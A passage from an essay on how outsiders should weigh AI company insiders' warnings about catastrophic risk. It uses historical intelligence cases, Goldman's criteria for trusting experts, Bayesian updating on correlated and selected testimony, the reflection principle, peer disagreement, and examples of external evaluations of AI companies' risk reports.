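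The people who first raised the alarm also had access to secrets, but they had estimated what Soviet factories could build, while the photographs showed what was at the launch sites. An AI company's impressions of how productive its staff have become resemble those estimates, and measurements of its unreleased models are closer to the photographs.

Officials' claims about Iraq's weapons held up worse. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles, and a presidential commission concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgements about these weapons. Much of the evidence for mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted lying.

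The officials mostly seem to have believed what they said. Many of them agreed, but their agreement added little because they relied on the same few sources. The agencies' public version of the assessment also left out many of the doubts in the classified version. Outsiders who assumed that the missing pages contained stronger evidence were mistaken.

Tobacco companies provide the opposite example. In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette maker, wrote in a confidential memo that nicotine was addictive. The US Surgeon General did not formally reach that conclusion until 1988. In 1994 the company's chief executive still told Congress that he believed nicotine was not addictive. The memo became public that year after a former employee of one of the company's law firms leaked thousands of company documents.

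In this case, insiders knew of a danger 25 years before the government confirmed it, and their employer had a financial reason to hide it. But they were describing a product that millions of people already used, and the company could study its effects directly, which nobody inside an AI company can do with a superintelligence.

### Why three cases give no base rate

These three cases were chosen because their outcomes differ, so they can't show that people with secret information are right to be more alarmed about a third of the time. Another three cases could all have had the same outcome.

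Even a random sample of three cases would be nearly useless for estimating how often insiders are right. If one of the three supported the insiders, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1 to 91 percent. The missile gap is also hard to classify, because insiders raised a false alarm in 1958 and were right to be calmer in 1961.

A proper base rate would require a list of every case in which people with secret information were more worried than the public, regardless of how it turned out. Nobody could complete that list, because some cases are still secret and an official who privately feared a disaster that never came has little reason to say so. Famous scandals are much easier to find.

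A forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community funded from 2011 to 2015 came closer to a fair comparison, because it scored many questions whose answers later became known. Superforecasters working from public information reportedly did about 30 percent better than intelligence analysts with classified access. Critics doubt the figure, since the analysts chose which questions to answer. Nobody knows whether they kept to their own fields, and some may have treated the exercise as a game. Classified material may also have been little help with many of the questions. Psychologists have also suggested that access might help less than it should because people in experiments tend to give information more weight when they believe it is secret.

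## How far should an insider's warning move someone who cannot see the evidence?

Past forecasts are only a rough guide to whom to trust, so an outsider who reads a warning like Coxon's still has to decide how much more to worry, if at all. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked more generally how people who can't judge a subject themselves can reasonably trust one expert more than another.

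Some philosophers had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert has to be blind, because the layperson doesn't have the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that a layperson can still have good reasons to think the expert's reasons are good. He imagined someone resting in a parked car with their eyes closed while a person nearby describes the passing traffic. The listener can reasonably believe the descriptions. If they then open their eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, they learn that the speaker was in no position to describe the traffic, even though they haven't checked any of the descriptions.

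Outsiders can check an insider's warning by asking whether the insider could observe what they describe. Hubinger could observe that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, but like everyone else, he could only predict what will happen over the next ten years.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that laypeople can use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, what other experts think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track record.

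Laypeople can check some parts of an expert's argument but not others. Only insiders know how well an unreleased model does research, but anyone can think about whether a government would shut down a data centre. For the rest, laypeople can watch how the debate goes. If one expert keeps answering the other's objections and the other never does, this is a modest sign that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are weak evidence of expertise, because a practised debater can give them without knowing much. The insiders do well by this test when they claim that nobody has a plan for superintelligence, since no company has responded by producing one. They do worse on how a disaster would lead to extinction, which Coxon and Hubinger mostly left unexplained.

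*Appraisals* by other experts include degrees, prizes and appointments. Hinton's Nobel Prize and Irving's former job as chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute show that qualified people respect their knowledge of AI. But no institution certifies anyone to forecast human extinction, so these credentials support what the two men say about AI systems more than what they say about the risk of extinction.

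To show how much *interests* can matter, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. Studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions 38 percent of the time, and studies funded by drug companies only 5 percent. The technology critic Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, urges caution about treating the AI industry as the most trustworthy source on where its technology is heading. The direction of the bias is less clear for AI than for drugs, though, because an employee with shares has a financial reason to sound calm. Goldman also describes how a whole research community can share a bias when its members exaggerate their evidence to win funding. Outsiders would struggle to notice this among AI safety researchers, because the experts they would naturally ask are in the same field.

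Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence. Today only specialists can tell whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check. Laypeople who repeatedly find that an expert was right about such things can infer that the expert knows something. Insiders can earn trust this way for claims about the speed of research, but not for forecasts of extinction.

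Other philosophers doubt that this approach helps laypeople much. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that judging the experts won't reliably lead a layperson to a better justified opinion. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, points to evidence that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices'. His objection is serious for Hubinger's "above 10 percent", a judgment under extreme uncertainty. It has less force against Hubinger's statement about what Anthropic lacks, which is closer to eyewitness testimony. Outsiders should therefore rely more on insiders' reports than on their predictions.

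### What one warning is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence should produce. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the warning = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the warning is if the risk is high than if it is low. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the risk is high, which is odds of 1 to 19. An insider then gives a warning that is 1.5 times as likely if the risk is high. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works the same way for any others:

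1/19 × 1.5 ≈ 0.079, or about 7%

The warning has moved the outsider by only two points, because insiders often warn even when the risk is low.

A 7 percent chance that the risk is high is different from a p(doom) of 7 percent. If "high" means a 30 percent chance of catastrophe and "low" means 1 percent, the outsider's p(doom) has risen from about 2.5 to 3.1 percent.

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, would probably put the likelihood ratio close to 1, so the warning would change almost nothing. In *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026), she argues that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless", so we learn little about the world from them. She contrasts nine forecasters who put the chance of AI killing most of humanity at 30.5 percent with a larger group who put the chance of extinction at 0.38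 percent. Some of this gap arises because the nine were forecasting a less extreme outcome, and by 2200 rather than 2100.

Véliz is right that forecasts this far apart can't all be accurate. But an insider's estimate could be far too high and still respond to what they see at work, just as a thermometer that always reads ten degrees too high still rises when the weather gets warmer. So a warning from someone who used to be calm can be informative even if their estimate is wrong.

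### Ten warnings, or one warning repeated

If ten insiders give such warnings independently, the outsider should multiply by 1.5 ten times:

1/19 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 3.0, or about 75%

If nine of them are only repeating the tenth, the outsider learns nothing from the nine and should stay at 7 percent. Goldman compares this to a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but adding followers doesn't make him more likely to be right.

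Goldman shows that the same problem can arise without slavish followers. A second person's agreement adds weight only if that person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong:

P(second agrees | first warns, risk is high) > P(second agrees | first warns, risk is low)

If a colleague agrees with 80 percent of an insider's correct warnings and 80 percent of the incorrect ones, the colleague's agreement adds no evidence. Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", but he had presumably not seen Anthropic's unreleased models and would probably have said the same whatever they could do. His agreement is therefore evidence that the public argument is reasonable, but not that Anthropic's secrets are alarming.

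Real insiders fall between these extremes, because they share newspapers, arguments and friends but don't simply copy one another. The earlier formula for correlated judgments converts ten warnings into an equivalent number of independent ones, and the outsider can then multiply by 1.5 once for each.

| Correlation between the ten insiders | Equivalent independent warnings | Chance that the risk is high |
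|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 31% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 7% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than halves the final estimate. Nobody can say which row is right, but an outsider who treats every new post on X as independent evidence will end up much too worried.

Goldman describes two ways a second person can be at least partly independent of the first. They may have evidence of their own, as when researchers at rival companies test different models. Or they may listen to the first person's reasons, look for flaws the first person missed, and agree only after finding none. Goldman adds that a small group can deserve more trust than a large one if its members are more reliable and more independent. Three researchers who had each tried to refute the argument for high risk might therefore deserve more trust than a long list of signatories.

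### Silence and reassurance

People who don't warn provide evidence too. Suppose that each employee has a 15 percent chance of warning the public if the risk is high and a 10 percent chance if it is low. A warning is then 1.5 times as likely if the risk is high, as before. But silence is slightly more likely if the risk is low, at 90 percent against 85. If one employee out of ten gives a warning and nine say nothing, and they decide independently, the combined likelihood ratio is

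1.5 × (0.85/0.90)⁹ ≈ 0.9

The outsider should end up at about 4.5 percent, slightly less worried than before anyone spoke, because one warning from ten employees is what we should expect if the risk is low.

Silence is much weaker evidence when people have other reasons to keep quiet. If contracts, friendships and shares reduce the two chances to 1.5 and 1 percent, the nine silent employees hardly matter, and the single warning brings the outsider's estimate back to about 7 percent. For the same reason, the silence of former OpenAI employees became better evidence that they were not alarmed after the company said in 2024 that it would not take away critics' equity.

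A reassuring statement is evidence of safety only if the speaker would have been less likely to make it in a dangerous situation. A company about to sell shares will usually sound reassuring either way. Silence from people who are free to speak can be more useful. When METR assessed in May 2026 whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, part of its evidence against this was that nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key area. This was sensible, because many people were using the model and would have had good reason to announce such a result.

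Outsiders also have to allow for how a warning reached them. The likelihood ratio of 1.5 is right for an insider whom the outsider picked in advance, but the public usually hears from insiders who chose to speak. Suppose each of a company's 2,000 employees has a 0.15 percent chance of warning the public if the risk is high and a 0.1 percent chance if it is low. The chance that at least one of them gives a warning is then 95 percent if the risk is high and 86 percent if it is low. Learning that at least one employee gave a warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, which moves the outsider from 5 to 5.5 percent. To learn more, the outsider needs to know how many employees gave warnings and how many were in a position to.

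### Changing one's mind in advance

Sometimes outsiders can predict how the evidence would affect them if they saw it. Suppose an outsider puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent and completely trusts an evaluator who is about to read a company's confidential data. The outsider thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the evaluator will come back with an estimate of 15 percent, and a 20 percent chance that the evaluator will come back with 2 percent. The outsider should then already be at

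0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 2% = 12.4%

An outsider who stays at 5 percent until the evaluator returns is ignoring something they already believe.

This reasoning goes back to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who proposed the reflection principle in 1984. He was writing about a person's own future opinions. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, illustrates the principle with the weather: supposing that tomorrow a person will put the chance of rain at 25 percent, they should put it at 25 percent today. In symbols,

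P(H | I will later give H probability x) = x

A person's estimate today should therefore equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Evidence can still surprise them, but they shouldn't expect it to raise or lower their estimate on average.

The average estimate an outsider would expect to reach after seeing the evidence matters more than how many people the evidence would worry. If an outsider puts the risk at 5 percent, and expects the evidence to have a 90 percent chance of raising that to 5.5 percent and a 10 percent chance of lowering it to 0.5 percent, the average is still 5 percent. The outsider would then have no reason to change their estimate in advance, even though most people who looked at the evidence would become slightly more worried and a few would become far less worried.

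In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved a related result about two people who start from the same probabilities and reason perfectly. If their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on, then the estimates must be equal, even if the two have never shown each other their evidence. This works because an estimate reveals something about the evidence behind it. If an insider listens to an outsider's reasons for saying 2 percent and still says 20, the outsider learns that the insider has evidence that outweighs those reasons. An insider can therefore show how strong the secret evidence is without revealing what it is.

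People who know each other's estimates often still disagree, as the worried and sceptical forecasters did after their long debate in 2023. At least one of Aumann's conditions must have failed, most likely the one requiring them to start with the same probabilities. So an outsider who thinks insiders were unusually worried to begin with can reasonably keep a lower estimate after hearing theirs.

Zvi Mowshowitz applied the argument about predictable changes of mind when METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. He said people with inside information were "already shouting from the rooftops" that what they had seen made them expect powerful AI soon and fear the result. He asked why others hadn't assumed that people who saw the data would normally react this way. He thought those who changed their minds a great deal after METR's report were probably right to do so, but that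 the change showed an earlier mistake.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who already thought the insiders honest and competent but waited for METR anyway. But a large change of mind doesn't prove an earlier mistake. Suppose someone thought Anthropic's staff were equally likely to be describing the speedup accurately or exaggerating it. They would put the chance of superhuman AI by 2030 at 40 percent if the staff were accurate and 10 percent if not, which averages to 25 percent. If METR's report then convinced them that the staff were accurate, they should move to 40 percent. Their earlier estimate was still reasonable, because METR might just as easily have found exaggeration, and they would then have moved to 10 percent.

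Seeing confidential data also may not make everyone more worried, since some of the researchers Buck Shlegeris heard from had hardly changed their views.

### When access changes more than the evidence

Critics of the reflection principle have often used stories like that of Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them. He could predict his future opinion but had no reason to adopt it early, and he had his crew tie him to the mast. Van Fraassen (1995) answered such objections while extending his principle. Elga discusses a man who expects to be drunk at midnight and confident that he can drive. The man shouldn't share that confidence while he is sober.

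Elga explains what has gone wrong by separating a person's information from their judgment. A drunk weather forecaster may have excellent information and draw bad conclusions from it. A sober forecaster may reason well but lack an important fact, such as that somebody has secretly been seeding the clouds to make it rain. Anyone who knows about the seeding should ask what she would predict if she knew too, rather than simply adopt her forecast. A civil servant who knows how governments behave in emergencies can likewise ask what an AI researcher who warns of catastrophe would conclude with that knowledge.

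A job at an AI company can change a person's judgment as well as their information, because it brings new colleagues and incentives. Suppose an outsider expects that a year at Anthropic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 15 percent, and thinks half of the rise would come from evidence and half from the mood of the office. They should move to about 10 percent now. If they think owning shares would make them underestimate the risk, they should go above 10 percent.

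When an insider's estimate of the risk rises, it is hard to decide how much of the rise to count as evidence. METR's evaluators stayed with the same employer, so outsiders have more reason to follow their change of mind than a new recruit's.

### When experts disagree and their reasons are secret

Suppose two experienced researchers at one company read the same confidential test results, and one puts the risk of catastrophe at 30 percent while the other puts it at 2 percent. What should an outsider believe?

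Elga thinks people should give the opinion of someone they regard as an equally good judge the same weight as their own. Otherwise, he argues, they could conclude that they were the better judge just by noticing disagreements and assuming that the other person had made most of the mistakes. The philosopher David Christensen also favours moving towards the other person's view. On this advice, each of the two researchers should move a long way towards the other's view.

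An outsider with no reason to prefer either researcher would also average the two estimates, but the result depends on the method. The ordinary average is 16 percent. Averaging on the scale of odds, where a move from 1 to 2 percent is about as large as one from 10 to 18 percent, gives less than 9 percent.

Thomas Kelly, another philosopher, objects that this ignores how good each person's reasons are. Suppose the worried researcher noticed a serious flaw in the tests that the calmer one overlooked. On Kelly's view, she should treat the disagreement as some evidence that she has made a mistake, but because her reasons are better, she need not move halfway toward her colleague's view.

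Kelly's advice is useful to the two researchers, because they can go back to the results and argue about the flaw. An outsider can't see which of them overlooked it, so can't use the advice to reach a particular number. But the advice does suggest that the outsider should look for someone who can weigh the reasons, or press the company to publish them. Until then, giving the two researchers equal weight is a sensible fallback.

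Elga admits that his view can seem spineless, since it appears to require people to give up their convictions on every subject where their peers disagree. This worry has little force for an outsider who has no opinion about the secret results, but it has more where the reasons are public. Outsiders can study whether governments would stop a dangerous company as well as the two researchers can, so they should weigh the arguments on that question themselves instead of averaging other people's answers. It would help if insiders reported what they think the tests showed separately from what they expect to follow, so that outsiders could defer to them on the results and argue about the predictions.

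Elga also thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If a trusted forecaster predicted that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, her listeners should conclude that something had gone wrong with her. Similarly, an outsider may discount an insider who claims to be certain that humanity will be extinct by next summer. But an outsider who rules out too much in advance will also dismiss a correct warning.

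### What makes a warning weigh more

A specific claim is easier to test than a general fear. In late 2026, several warnings about encryption were specific, but their grounds were secret. TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate* recounts a Guardian report that AI companies were holding back a "bombshell" that could undermine the security of banks and governments within months. The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, then warned that privately disclosed developments in AI were a significant threat to information security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent company and others urged organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The columnist inferred that AI can break widely used encryption, or soon will be able to.

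As with extinction, outsiders could not examine the evidence for these warnings. But the warnings specified what was at risk, roughly when, and what people should do about it, so the public will fairly soon be able to judge them. The agency's support is also some evidence for them, because the agency has its own codebreaking experts, though it may have relied on the same disclosures as the companies.

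A specific claim should also come with a probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* discusses an Anthropic forecast definite enough that the post's author expected events to clearly disprove it by the middle of 2027. But Anthropic never made clear how likely it thought the forecast was. Some of its statements, such as "we expect", suggested a probability above 50 percent, and others did not. If the forecast fails, outsiders will not be able to tell how badly Anthropic misjudged the odds.

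A warning is more likely to be sincere if the speaker accepted a financial cost to give it, as Kokotajlo did. Someone who wants attention or customers would give the same warning whether the risk was high or low, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Few people would give up millions of dollars to win attention or customers, though those who sacrifice the most may be the most certain rather than the best informed. Executives usually give up little when they offer reassurance. Véliz adds that executives with fortunes and bunkers may believe they are safer than they are, while other people bear most of the risk.

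A *stated earlier estimate* lets outsiders work out how strong the insider found the evidence. Suppose an insider announces that their estimate of the risk is 15 percent, and that it was 2 percent when they were hired. Their odds have grown by a factor of

(15/85) ÷ (2/98) ≈ 8.6

An outsider at 5 percent who trusted this person completely and had seen none of the same evidence could multiply their own odds by 8.6, which would bring them to about 31 percent. That would usually be too much, because some of the insider's change will have come from news the outsider has already taken into account. If public news explains a factor of 3, the outsider should multiply their odds only by the remaining factor of about 2.9, which gives about 13 percent. The insider needs to share only two numbers for this calculation, and neither reveals a trade secret.

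A *check by someone with access* can show whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR agreed with Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it criticised the report's evidence. It was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Readers who knew only that METR agreed would have thought better of Anthropic's reasoning than METR did.

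An evaluator can also tell the public whether a company has hidden something for a bad reason. In a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR found that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately.

Such a check is more useful when the evaluator has access to several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also gave METR nonpublic information about how they used and monitored AI internally. With this access, an evaluator can tell whether a fault is limited to one company's models or shared by all of them, which an employee of one company usually can't. But an error in METR's methods would probably affect its findings at all four companies, so outsiders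 might learn more from a second evaluator than from a fifth company.
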